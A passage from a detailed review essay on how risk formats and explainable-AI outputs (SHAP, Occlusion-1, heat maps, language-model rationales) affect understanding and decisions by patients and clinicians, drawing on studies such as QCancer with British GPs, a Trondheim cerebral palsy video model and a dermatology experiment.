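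A chart of Joyce's SHAP scores also leaves out the 68 in 100 people like her who don't have the cancer, so it may exaggerate the risk in the same way. This is only an inference, because Ancker and colleagues don't include attribution charts in their list of formats, but it would be easy to test.

Comparing a patient with a baseline patient may itself affect the patient's judgments. In one high-credibility experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, everyone had the same numerical risk, but some were told it was above average and others that it was below. The first group rated a drug's effect as more important. Almost any 65-year-old with symptoms will look alarming next to the baseline patient in Joyce's explanation.

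Wording that stresses the good or the bad outcome can also change decisions. In one experiment, people choose between two programmes for 600 sick people. The first will certainly save 200, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first. When the researchers describe the same programmes by deaths (400 will certainly die, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will), more people choose the second. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as moderate. They have strong evidence that people are more likely to choose a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

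Not every experiment finds that positive or negative wording changes how people judge a treatment. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a trial in Split, Croatia, in which 91 people read a summary of medical research with either positive or negative wording. The trial found no difference between the groups in how effective they thought the treatment was, whether they would use it, or how well they understood the summary. With about 45 people per group, researchers would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so the result is compatible with a modest effect.

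These experiments show that the same risk feels larger in one format than in another, but they can't show which impression is right. Ancker and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of this part of their review. If people tend to take a 5% risk less seriously than they should, "1 in 20" may bring them closer to a sensible reaction. The usual advice to avoid that format seems a fair default for someone who doesn't want to steer the patient, but it assumes that the calmer reaction is better.

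### Formats that help people calculate and remember

Suppose, as an invented example, that a leaflet reports the deaths of 5 of 100 untreated patients and 16 of 800 treated patients. A reader who compares 5 with 16 will think the treatment is dangerous, although it cut the death rate from 5% to 2%. Using the same denominator for both, as in 50 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000, prevents this mistake. Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence, from four findings, that matching denominators help people calculate.

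People find "1 in 40" and "1 in 20" harder to work with than 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000. In the "1 in X" format, a bigger number means a smaller risk. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker say without qualification that this format makes it difficult to tell which of two probabilities is larger, but the review rates that evidence as weak. Two experiments found this difficulty. Two others did not, and in one of those "1 in X" did better than percentages.

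Benda and colleagues reported that, in four of five findings, rates such as "25 in 100" worked better than percentages and "1 in X" for calculating differences. But in a large experiment on drug information, people answered questions about differences better with percentages. Both results may be right, since subtracting numbers is a different task from finding an answer in a table.

Extra decimals seem to make a number harder to remember. In an experiment with an online cancer risk calculator, people remembered whole numbers best and did worse with each added decimal place, up to three. They also trusted the figure most when it had no more than one decimal, and tended to think the risk was higher when it had more. It is therefore better to write 10% than 9.966%. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence on recall as weak because it comes from only this one study, but the study was large and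 well run, and there is little reason to show the extra decimals. This counts against the three decimal places in Joyce's scores.

Another format is "heart age", which expresses a risk of heart disease as the age of a typical person with that risk. People may remember it better than a percentage, as they still did after two weeks in one good experiment. But heart age doesn't seem to motivate people more than other formats, and different calculators work it out differently.

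Most other questions about comprehension have no good answer yet. Ancker and colleagues found six comparisons of how easily people find or remember a single number when it is written as a percentage, as "1 in X" or in a similar format, and the results conflict. The evidence is strong that people remember an icon array made of human figures better than one made of blocks, but it rests on two findings and doesn't help someone choosing between an icon array and a sentence. The review's 11 findings on whether numbers or charts are better for finding or remembering a probability also conflict. Two of them come from similar experiments by the same team on explaining the risks and benefits of research to parents. The parents did best with icon arrays in one experiment and with a table of numbers in the other.

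Most experiments also don't test whether people know what a probability refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, warns against stating only that the chance of developing diabetes is 10%, because this leaves out which people the figure is based on and the period it covers. Its preferred wording is "every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". Someone who believes that "32%" means a tumour has grown to 32% of a dangerous size, or that the test is 32% accurate, can still answer a recall question correctly.

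### Testing the advice to add a picture

People who write for patients are often told to add a picture to the numbers. The table shows what happened when researchers tried this. The grades for single probabilities come from Ancker and colleagues, and those for differences come from Benda and colleagues.

| What the researchers measured | What adding a chart did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the difference between two probabilities | Helped | Strong |
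| Calculating with single probabilities | Helped in five of eight findings | Moderate |
| Picking the larger of several probabilities | Helped in some experiments, no difference in others | Weak |
| Finding or remembering a single probability | Two findings better, two the same, one worse | Insufficient |
| How large a single risk feels, next to "4 in 100" | Made almost no difference | Strong |
| Willingness to act on a difference | Icon arrays increased it and bar charts did not | Moderate |

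The strongest evidence for using pictures is that they help people calculate. But Ancker and colleagues think that whoever writes the information should do the arithmetic so that patients don't have to. If a leaflet includes the result, such as "the treatment prevents 5 heart attacks in every 100 people", the reader has nothing to work out, and most of the picture's advantage may disappear. Pictures seem to help much less with the simpler task of understanding one number, which is what Joyce has to do.

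The last row of the table calls for some caution because pairs of icon arrays made people more willing to act, but the evidence that they help people find or remember numbers is inconsistent. A picture may persuade people without informing them, and a developer who measures only whether patients follow the advice could mistake persuasion for understanding.

A Dutch experiment on information about breast-cancer treatment had a similar result. It compared text, a bar graph and an icon array and found no medium-sized difference between them (conventionally, about half a standard deviation), though small benefits remain possible. The result suggests that a picture can't be relied on to make up for a poor explanation.

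Pictures sometimes help people read probabilities. If a leaflet has already used "1 in 12", adding an icon array with one coloured figure and 11 white ones brings people's sense of the risk back down. Benda and colleagues also describe an experiment in which icon arrays reduced the mistakes people made when the treated and untreated groups differed in size. The benefit was greatest for people reading in a language other than their own.

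The design of the picture also matters, because some designs mislead. Randomly scattering the coloured figures in an icon array makes it harder to see which of two risks is larger, and grouping them together fixes this. Pie charts often did worst. In one experiment, people read a bar chart less accurately when its vertical axis started at 400 instead of zero.

A chart's effect presumably depends on the reader's graph literacy, but we can't tell from the review. Schapira (2025) notes in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication* that the studies reported education, literacy and income too inconsistently for the review team to analyse them. Ancker and colleagues also had too few comparable papers to separate people by numeracy. This gap is serious because the people who struggle most with a sentence full of numbers may well also struggle most with a chart,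 and an average over everybody would hide that.

Schapira also points out that many participants weren't patients. Researchers recruited them at universities, in jury pools and on online survey sites. A healthy student reading about a stranger's cancer risk has less at stake than Joyce and will probably read more calmly. Schapira thinks a person in cancer treatment may respond to a format differently from a healthy person imagining an illness.

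People's preferences offer little guidance on how to show probabilities. There is moderate evidence that they prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing differences, but the evidence for single probabilities is inconsistent. Liking a chart is also closer to feeling that one understands it than to understanding it when tested.

### How the evidence compares with the decision aid standards

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options and their likely outcomes to help a patient choose. In 2021, the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration published two papers on how to present probabilities in these aids. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker checked all 35 of the papers' recommendations against their own review and found nothing that contradicted them. They found strong support for showing the whole group in a chart, keeping denominators the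 same, and avoiding "1 in X", relative risk and words in place of numbers. They found weaker evidence for putting a number in context or adding a label such as "high".

That last point offers limited reassurance, because the review can't contradict a recommendation that few people have tested, and its most common verdict on comprehension was "insufficient". Both projects also concluded that no single format is best for everything. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that they can't recommend how to present a set of numbers until they know what the presenter wants the reader to be able to do.

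The standards and the review both recommend further research on how to communicate uncertainty and whether interactive displays help, and AI predictions make these questions more pressing.

### Uncertainty

Barreñada and colleagues found that one patient's estimate can vary widely depending on how developers build the model, so an honest explanation might give a range, such as "between 15% and 54%". Few experiments have tested such ranges.

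Experiments on showing people the uncertainty in a probability have confusing results. Ancker and colleagues report weak evidence that people answer questions better about "10%" than about "8 to 12%". But in the main experiment behind this, people who saw a range had to report its highest value, which is a slightly harder question, so the format may not explain the difference. Ancker and colleagues also report 12 findings on how large the risk feels. In five, showing the uncertainty made people think the risk was higher or worry about it more, and in the other seven it had no effect. A single experiment compared narrow and wide ranges, and only the wide one made the risk feel larger. If that holds up, showing uncertainty would most frighten the patients whose predictions are least certain.

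In three findings, adding a sentence such as "we can't predict the future of any one person" made no difference to how people saw the risk. Ancker and colleagues grade these findings as moderate evidence in one table and weak in another, which shows how much judgement goes into the grades. People may not have taken in the uncertainty, since being told about it didn't change their view of the number. A developer who adds such a sentence may therefore do no harm, but may not inform patients either.

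Nobody knows whether showing uncertainty makes people trust a prediction less. The review has only five findings on this and grades the evidence as insufficient. This matters for AI systems because a range might discourage patients from following a wrong prediction or make them ignore a good one.

Benda and colleagues found no studies of uncertainty in differences between probabilities. An Occlusion-1 score is such a difference, between two uncertain predictions, and no research suggests how to explain it to a patient.

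### Interactive displays

Patients often use a prediction model through a web page that lets them change the inputs. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) explains why research doesn't yet show that this kind of interactivity helps. There are few studies, and they tested very different things, including avatars, spinners and charts that people had to draw.

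Interactive and animated charts sometimes worked less well than static ones. In one experiment, people who had to draw the probability on an interactive icon array were worse at choosing the treatment with the lowest risk than people who looked at a finished array. In another, people remembered risks better from a plain icon array with numbers than from a spinner they could turn. Animated icon arrays were no better than static ones for comparing two risks, and were sometimes worse. Seven findings suggest that interacting with a chart has no effect on how large a risk feels.

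The experiment in the review most similar to an AI explanation was about colorectal cancer. Some people saw their own risk on a fixed scale, and others could switch risk factors on and off and watch the risk change. Switching a factor off is roughly what Occlusion-1 does, except that here the person chooses which factor to reset. People who could switch the factors remembered their risk no better and were no more or less concerned.

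That experiment measured memory and worry. It didn't test whether people mistook the change on the screen for one they could make in their lives, a mistake that Joyce's scores could lead people to make. Switching a factor off by hand might make that mistake more likely, because the patient does something and the risk goes down. It might make it less likely if the page lets people switch off their age and they notice that this is absurd. A chatbot that answers a patient's questions about a prediction is a different kind of interaction, and none of the features in these experiments is similar to it.

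## Studies of developers and clinicians using explanations

Computer scientists designed most explanation methods for developers and medical experts. If a SHAP chart doesn't help clinicians much, a simpler version probably won't help patients much either.

### Predicting cerebral palsy from video

Cerebral palsy is a lifelong disorder of movement that results from damage to the developing brain. At St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, specially trained clinicians screen infants who had complications before or during birth. Nine in ten of these infants don't have cerebral palsy, but clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two. An earlier answer would spare many parents a long wait, and could let affected infants start treatment before six months, when the brain is still very adaptable.

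Researchers at the hospital and the university there trained an image recognition model on 557 videos of screened infants to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers and three clinicians for 18 months, during which they tried the tool on nine infants.

The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of how the model worked. Several developers later traced this expectation to their own worries. They felt responsible for the predictions and wanted to know which patterns the model had learned before they trusted it with babies. One data scientist said that the team had "placed the same intentions onto the end-user without actually asking them". Asking the clinicians early on hadn't helped much, because they couldn't say in the abstract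 what they would need.

The team showed the clinicians predictions without explanations and waited for questions. To avoid influencing treatment, they revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do next. The model gave the first infant 1%, and the clinicians agreed and had little to discuss. It also gave the second infant 1%, but a specialist called Hanne had noticed some slightly worrying signs and wanted to examine the child again in three months. She asked to see what in the video the model had based its prediction on, so that she could compare its reasoning with hers.

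The developers then spent three days watching the clinicians work. When the three clinicians disagreed about one infant, the one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second stretch of video, pointing and saying almost nothing, until the other two saw them as well. The developers decided to let the clinicians do the same with the model, so they graphed the risk it gave to each five-second window of the video. The model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, though the clinicians had seen no signs, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when nothing else is wrong.

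The model gave the eighth infant a 76% risk after the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She studied the graph, watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph only breaks the model's output into smaller pieces. It doesn't show whether the fist or the foot raised the figure, so it isn't an explanation in the usual XAI sense. It was useful because the clinicians could watch the same five seconds of video and judge for themselves. A parent with the same graph could find those five seconds too, but would not know what a worrying movement looks like.

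Sporsem and colleagues connect this with the computer scientist Tim Miller's idea of Evaluative AI. Miller argues that a system should give people evidence for and against several possibilities and leave the judgement to them, rather than recommend an answer and then defend it.

The case study shows how three clinicians came to trust a tool, but not whether their trust was justified. The eighth infant was too young for a confident diagnosis, so nobody could know at the time whether the model or the clinicians had judged the child correctly. The clinicians also judged each case before they saw the prediction. In routine use, they might see the prediction first and then look for signs that fit it.

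### What hospital staff ask for

In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies published between 2020 and 2024 in which hospital staff gave their views on a system with AI explanations. Most of the systems were still prototypes.

In nine of the studies, staff wanted explanations mainly to check the output. Dietitians, for example, looked at the contributing factors when they doubted a malnutrition score. In eight studies, staff also wanted something to act on. One participant wanted to see "modifiable things", since nobody can change a history of high blood pressure. But Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of these models and explanations were not meant for choosing treatments. Like patients, clinicians may therefore mistake a sign of illness for a cause, although their medical knowledge could help them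 correct the mistake.

Staff often disliked the way the explanations looked. In four studies they had trouble with SHAP plots or values, and one intensive-care clinician said, "I am not a mathematician". They found decimals, negative percentages and percentages that didn't add up to 100 confusing, and Joyce's explanation has all three. They preferred whole numbers, simple bar charts, related factors in groups with the largest first, and extra detail only on request. Some doctors also wrongly assumed that a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays had used the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which it displayed next to the score.

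In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), staff who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP once someone had briefly explained what the values were. One was pleased that the model gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, because they would have guessed the same.

Clinicians seem to find explanations convincing when they match what the clinicians already believe. In one study in the review, developers instead hoped to discover something new from the explanations. A clinician in that study said that if the system kept pointing to an unfamiliar blood marker, they couldn't tell whether it was producing "utter nonsense" or had found something doctors had missed. Checking explanations against clinical knowledge is sensible, but a model can list all the familiar factors and still give an estimate that is far too high.

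Doctors who don't interpret X-rays themselves may want information from outside the X-ray that supports an AI's result, rather than an explanation of the model. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 doctors who refer patients to them. The referring doctors often wanted this kind of supporting information, which the paper calls justification. They were most likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI or weren't sure who was right.

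Clinicians also want to know which patients a model is meant for. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to compare their own patients with the people in the training data, and they wanted specific warnings about when not to use the model. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. One group of researchers applied it to decisions about the first treatment. SHAP scores would not have revealed this mistake, because they would have explained the misapplied predictions just as clearly.

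This is close to the patient's question about whether a prediction applies to them. Clinicians have a better chance of answering it because they know which differences between patients matter, so they can interpret a list of who was in the training data.

Explanations may also matter less as people get used to a tool. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate, with reasons from two XAI methods that sometimes disagreed. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alert first, and the other didn't list it. The clinicians weren't very concerned about this as long as the alert was accurate. They thought explanations were important for gaining their trust at first, but less important once they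 knew how well a tool worked. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study didn't test how clinicians would respond to a false alert with plausible reasons.

### Experiments that measured decisions

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how it affects their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors prescribed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with advice from an AI. They rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), adding an explanation to a prediction did not significantly improve clinicians' trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding. Clinicians with less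 expertise found the tool more helpful, with or without the explanation.

Explanations in medical language have had more effect. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was given alone, with SHAP scores, or with both SHAP scores and a written clinical explanation. They accepted it most readily when it included the clinical explanation.

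Developers can use that finding to get clinicians to accept advice, but an experiment that measures only acceptance would count deference as a success. Researchers also need to know how often the clinicians were correct.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in the radiologists' own words. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

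Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The 7.2-point difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the radiologists. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the short answer. Radiologists who simply copied its answers would therefore have gained 5 points from the step-by-step version, so the reasoning itself need not have added much.

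The list of five diagnoses resembles what Miller recommends, since it sets out the evidence on several possibilities. Radiologists who saw it did only 2.5 points better than those who worked alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing more options doesn't by itself improve a decision, but this result doesn't refute Miller's idea, because GPT-4's first choice was right in only 65% of these cases and the radiologists couldn't choose which possibilities to explore.

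Reviews can make explanations look better than they are by crediting them with the benefit of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found 34 studies that measured decisions, and counts 23 as positive and four as showing no change. In one of the positive studies, an experiment in neurosurgery, doctors were 82.5% accurate alone and 88.5% accurate with an AI that gave both a prediction and a heat map. But they were 87.7% accurate with the prediction alone, so the heat map added less than a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Some of the other 22 positive results may have the same problem.

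### British GPs and QCancer

A research group at Imperial College London has studied how GPs respond to QCancer. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 GPs descriptions of 20 fictitious patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the risk and said how inclined they were to refer. They then saw QCancer's risk estimate, without being told the algorithm's name, and could revise both answers.

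In a study by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs who saw an algorithm's risk estimate became more or less inclined to refer in 26% of cases and reversed their decision in 3%. Their decisions then agreed more often with NICE's 3% referral threshold. The estimate most affected GPs who had underestimated the risk. Half of the GPs had first read how researchers developed the algorithm and how accurate it was. This improved their opinion of the algorithm but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

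The 3% can look like stubbornness, but the GPs listened more than it suggests. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, analysed the same experiment using a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A GP who first estimates 4%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 10% and settles on 7%, halfway between the two, has given the algorithm a weight of 0.5. In most experiments with advice from other people, the weight is well below 0.5, often only 0.2 to 0.3. The GPs gave the algorithm an average weight of about 0.5, and didn't give it much less when its estimate was far from their own. In an earlier interview study, experienced GPs had said they ignored an algorithm that conflicted with their judgement.

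Large changes in an estimate often leave the decision the same. If a GP lowers an estimate from 30% to 15%, the patient still needs an urgent referral. The algorithm's estimates for the 20 or so patients ranged from under 1% to 57%, so many of the decisions were not close. GPs who had already made the right decision also had no reason to change it.

The patient descriptions contained only the factors that QCancer uses, so the GPs had no information beyond what the algorithm had. A GP who trusted its accuracy could reasonably have adopted its estimate outright. In a consultation, GPs would also see how ill the patient looked and remember earlier visits, which would give them a better reason to choose a figure between their own estimate and the algorithm's.

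Rago and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, report that the group then tested an explanation in 2023 by adding a chart that showed how much each factor had contributed to the prediction. The chart did not make GPs trust or use the algorithm more. The researchers suspected that the GPs had found it hard to understand. Or the GPs may have learned nothing new from it, because they already know that blood in the stool is a warning sign.

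The obstacle may also be the clinician's attitudes rather than the prediction. Earlier evidence indicates that some GPs are consistently more inclined to refer than others. In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 GPs about their attitudes to false alarms, missed cancers and uncertainty to see whether these predicted their referrals. If a GP refers few people because they dislike sending healthy patients for tests, explaining the risk estimate won't address that reluctance.

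### How well clinicians handle probabilities

Sivaprasad and Reiter argue for separate patient explanations on the assumption that health professionals can interpret probabilities. Many can't do so reliably when working out what a test result means.

Suppose 1% of people have a virus, and a test detects 80% of infections but also gives a false positive to 9.6% of uninfected people. Someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being infected, because false positives from the large uninfected group outnumber the few true positives. Many people would say that this person is probably infected.

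Natural frequencies, which are counts that follow one group of people through each step, make this easier to see. Of 1,000 people, 10 are infected, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. Unlike a simple frequency such as "32 out of 100", natural frequencies show which larger group each smaller group came from.

The same calculation can be done with odds and likelihood ratios. The odds compare the number of people with the infection to the number without it, here 10 to 990. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, about 8 for this test. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by about 8.

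In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave this problem in both formats, in random order, to 167 fifth-year medical students and 162 psychology students in Germany. They also asked the students what two positive results in a row would mean.

| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
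| Before the test | 10 in 1,000 infected | 10 to 990 |
| After one positive result | 8 in 103 | 80 to 990 |
| Students who got this right | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive results | 6 in 15 | 640 to 990 |
| Students who got this right | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Even in the better format, nearly two-thirds of the students got the single-test question wrong. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to give the share of infected people who test positive, 8 in 10, as the chance that someone who tests positive is infected, which is ten times too high. Odds worked better for two tests, because students only had to multiply by 8 again, but almost nine in ten still got the answer wrong. Students also thought the same test was more accurate when they saw its likelihood ratios.

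The medical students had not yet been trained in risk communication, and practising doctors may do better. But Schulz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such problems in which 76% of participants, who included medical professionals and lay people, gave the wrong answer. The trial also doesn't show whether doctors read a simple percentage better than patients do, because it included no patients and tested a harder task.

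A prediction model does this sum for the doctor, so Joyce's 32% already takes her symptoms into account. The doctor needs the skill when the model has left something out. Suppose Joyce's GP receives an abnormal blood result that the model didn't use, and that it doubles the odds of cancer (an invented figure). Her odds rise from 32:68 to 64:68, which makes the risk about 48%. A GP who can't do this will have to guess how much to raise the risk, and one who doubles the percentage will wrongly tell her 64%.

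### Checking an explanation against the patient

Clinicians are trained to interpret health information, but many struggle with SHAP charts and conditional probabilities. The explanations that helped them most pointed to something they could check against a second source of evidence, which most patients lack. Hanne could compare the graph with a video she knew how to read, and a radiologist can look for the abnormality that GPT-4 describes.

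On this view, doctors should be worse off when they can't judge the evidence themselves. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), doctors diagnosed most accurately when advice labelled as AI-generated included marks on the X-ray. Those who didn't specialise in reading X-rays gained much more than those who did. But all the advice was correct, so a doctor who followed it blindly would have done just as well as one who looked carefully at the marks.

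Clinicians seem ready to follow AI advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians judged whether patients needed to go to hospital, with help from an AI and three kinds of explanation. They generally rated SHAP as the most understandable and actionable, and they agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average. The researchers see a risk of deference in this, although the rate alone doesn't prove that the clinicians deferred.

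The timing of the advice probably matters too. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians judging skin conditions did best with the prediction alone, and people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. In the Trondheim study, the clinicians always decided first, which may partly explain why a 76% prediction made them look again without simply changing their minds.

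None of these experiments varied whether clinicians had examined the patient while keeping the explanation the same, so the importance of the examination is an inference. A study could test it by giving some clinicians the five-second graph with the video and others the graph alone. If both groups caught the model's mistakes equally often, clinicians' advantage would come from reading the explanation, and training patients to read such graphs might help them.

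Patients can at least check some of the inputs. Joyce knows better than her GP whether she smokes 20 cigarettes a day and when she first had trouble swallowing.

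## Experiments that gave lay and medically trained people the same explanations

Most experiments so far recruited either lay people or clinicians, and comparing the two groups across separate studies takes a lot of guesswork. Two experiments recruited both lay and medically trained people. Rago and colleagues showed explanations of QCancer's predictions to lay people and medical students, and tested how well each group understood them. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed lay people, medical students and doctors photographs of skin with an AI's assessment, which was sometimes wrong.

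### Ratings of the QCancer explanations

Rago and colleagues recruited 99 members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 69 medical students at British universities. Each participant read about four fictitious patients like Joyce Acorn, two with a predicted risk below the 3% referral threshold and two above it. Each description came with QCancer's figure and an explanation of it. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two of the patients. For the other two, half of the participants saw Occlusion-1 scores as a chart, and half saw the same scores as sentences.

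After each explanation, participants typed in the factor that mattered most. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. On a new page, they chose one of four definitions of the percentages in the explanation.

Participants typed in the factor as an attention check, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of the four right. The researchers excluded five members of the public who got none right, leaving 94. Some of those five may have been paying attention but unable to read the explanations, in which case the results make the explanations look slightly better than they were.

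| Average rating of own understanding | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public felt they understood the text best. Those who saw both the text and a SHAP chart rated the text about 0.8 points higher than the chart (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2), roughly a third of a standard deviation. They rated the two kinds of chart almost the same, although SHAP's calculation is far more complicated. This is not very surprising, because both charts show six coloured bars and only the captions explain that the percentages mean different things.

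The students also felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, by about 0.7 points, but they rated the Occlusion-1 chart as highly as the text. Perhaps they were more used to reading charts, but the experiment didn't measure graph literacy.

Rago and colleagues had expected the simpler method to do better, and concluded that the format of an explanation often matters more than its content. The public's ratings fit that conclusion, but the experiment didn't include a text version of SHAP, so it can't fully separate the effects of format and content. The cleanest test of format compares Occlusion-1 as text with Occlusion-1 as a chart, with about 47 people in each group. The text's advantage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9 points.

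Trust was moderate, with the public giving average ratings out of 10 of 4.82 for SHAP charts, 5.06 for Occlusion-1 charts and 5.41 for the text. Only the difference between the text and the SHAP charts was statistically significant. The students trusted Occlusion-1 charts about 0.6 points more than SHAP charts, but their trust in the text was not significantly higher than in SHAP charts. Both groups had rated their trust in medical AI at about 5 before the experiment. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the results can't show whether any explanation made people trust QCancer more than the prediction alone would have.

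### Choosing the right definition

People may rate an explanation highly because it is easy to read, so Rago and colleagues also asked what the percentages meant. For Occlusion-1, the right answer was the change in predicted risk when a factor is reset to its baseline value. For SHAP, it was the factor's representative importance, based on different combinations of the other factors. The other two options, that the percentage is the factor's share of the risk or the average risk of patients with that factor, were wrong for both methods.

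The caption above each explanation gave the right answer in similar words, so a participant with a good memory could have matched the wording without understanding the method.

The paper reports the results as odds. Odds of 0.46 mean 46 right answers for every 100 wrong ones, so 46 out of 146 answers, or 32%, were right. Someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

| Chose the right definition (95% interval) | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
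|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 32% (19 to 43) | 24% (9 to 38) |
| Medical students | 24% (11 to 47) | 39% (28 to 52) |

Only the students' 39% for Occlusion-1 is reliably better than guessing. The public scored 24% on explanations whose average ratings for felt understanding were 5.5 as a chart and 6.6 as text. The researchers combined the chart and text groups for this test, so we don't know whether the people who felt they understood the text actually understood it any better.

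In the table, the public appears to have done slightly better with SHAP, but the paper's direct comparison slightly favours Occlusion-1 (odds ratio 1.14, interval 0.73 to 1.78). Both results are compatible with no difference, which is probably the safest reading.

The researchers acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. It was also harder than anything a patient would face, because each participant saw both methods, and the right answer for one was a wrong answer for the other. Anyone who remembered both captions but mixed them up would have scored zero. Patients also don't need to be able to define an Occlusion-1 score. It would be fairer to ask what the model would predict for a woman like Joyce who had no difficulty swallowing, since a reader who answered 1.1% would have understood what matters.

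Some participants may have read the percentages as shares of the patient's risk, but the researchers scored answers only as right or wrong, so they can't say how common that mistake was. Participants could nearly always find the most important factor, but people can do that by picking the longest bar or the sentence with the biggest number, without knowing what the number measures.

The medical students' ratings and scores overlapped with the public's in almost every comparison. The clearest difference was that the students were better at defining Occlusion-1. This is some evidence against a sharp divide between professionals who can understand explanations and patients who can't. But the students were 22 on average, and experienced doctors might have done differently.

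The 94 members of the public were also not much like patients. The survey asked them to consider the cases "as if you were their doctor", and a few had medical experience. They earned an average of $4.50 at a rate of $21.20 an hour, so they spent about 13 minutes on the whole survey. A real patient with a 32% chance of cancer would presumably spend longer on the explanation, and might be too frightened to take it in.

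### Telling a mole from a melanoma

Xu and colleagues tested how people use an explanation when the AI is wrong, which the QCancer experiment did not. They asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The participants first worked through a short lesson on warning signs, such as an irregular border or several colours. Each then judged 12 photographs from a set with equal numbers of melanomas and moles and of lighter and darker skin.

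An AI trained on skin images gave its verdict on every photograph. The researchers picked the photographs so that it was right about ten of each person's 12, or 83%, which is close to its real accuracy. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the advice. The simplest showed only the verdict and how confident the AI was. The second added a heat map. The third showed three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI's verdict. The fourth gave reasons in a few bullet points written by the language model GPT-4V.

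The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and another AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no access to how the other AI had reached the diagnosis, so its text was an argument for that diagnosis. A heat map has its own problems, but it at least comes from the diagnostic model's own calculations.

Half of the participants judged each photograph alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The other half saw the advice from the start. Only the first group gave unaided answers to compare, so the figures for improvement must come from that group, which had roughly 80 people for each version.

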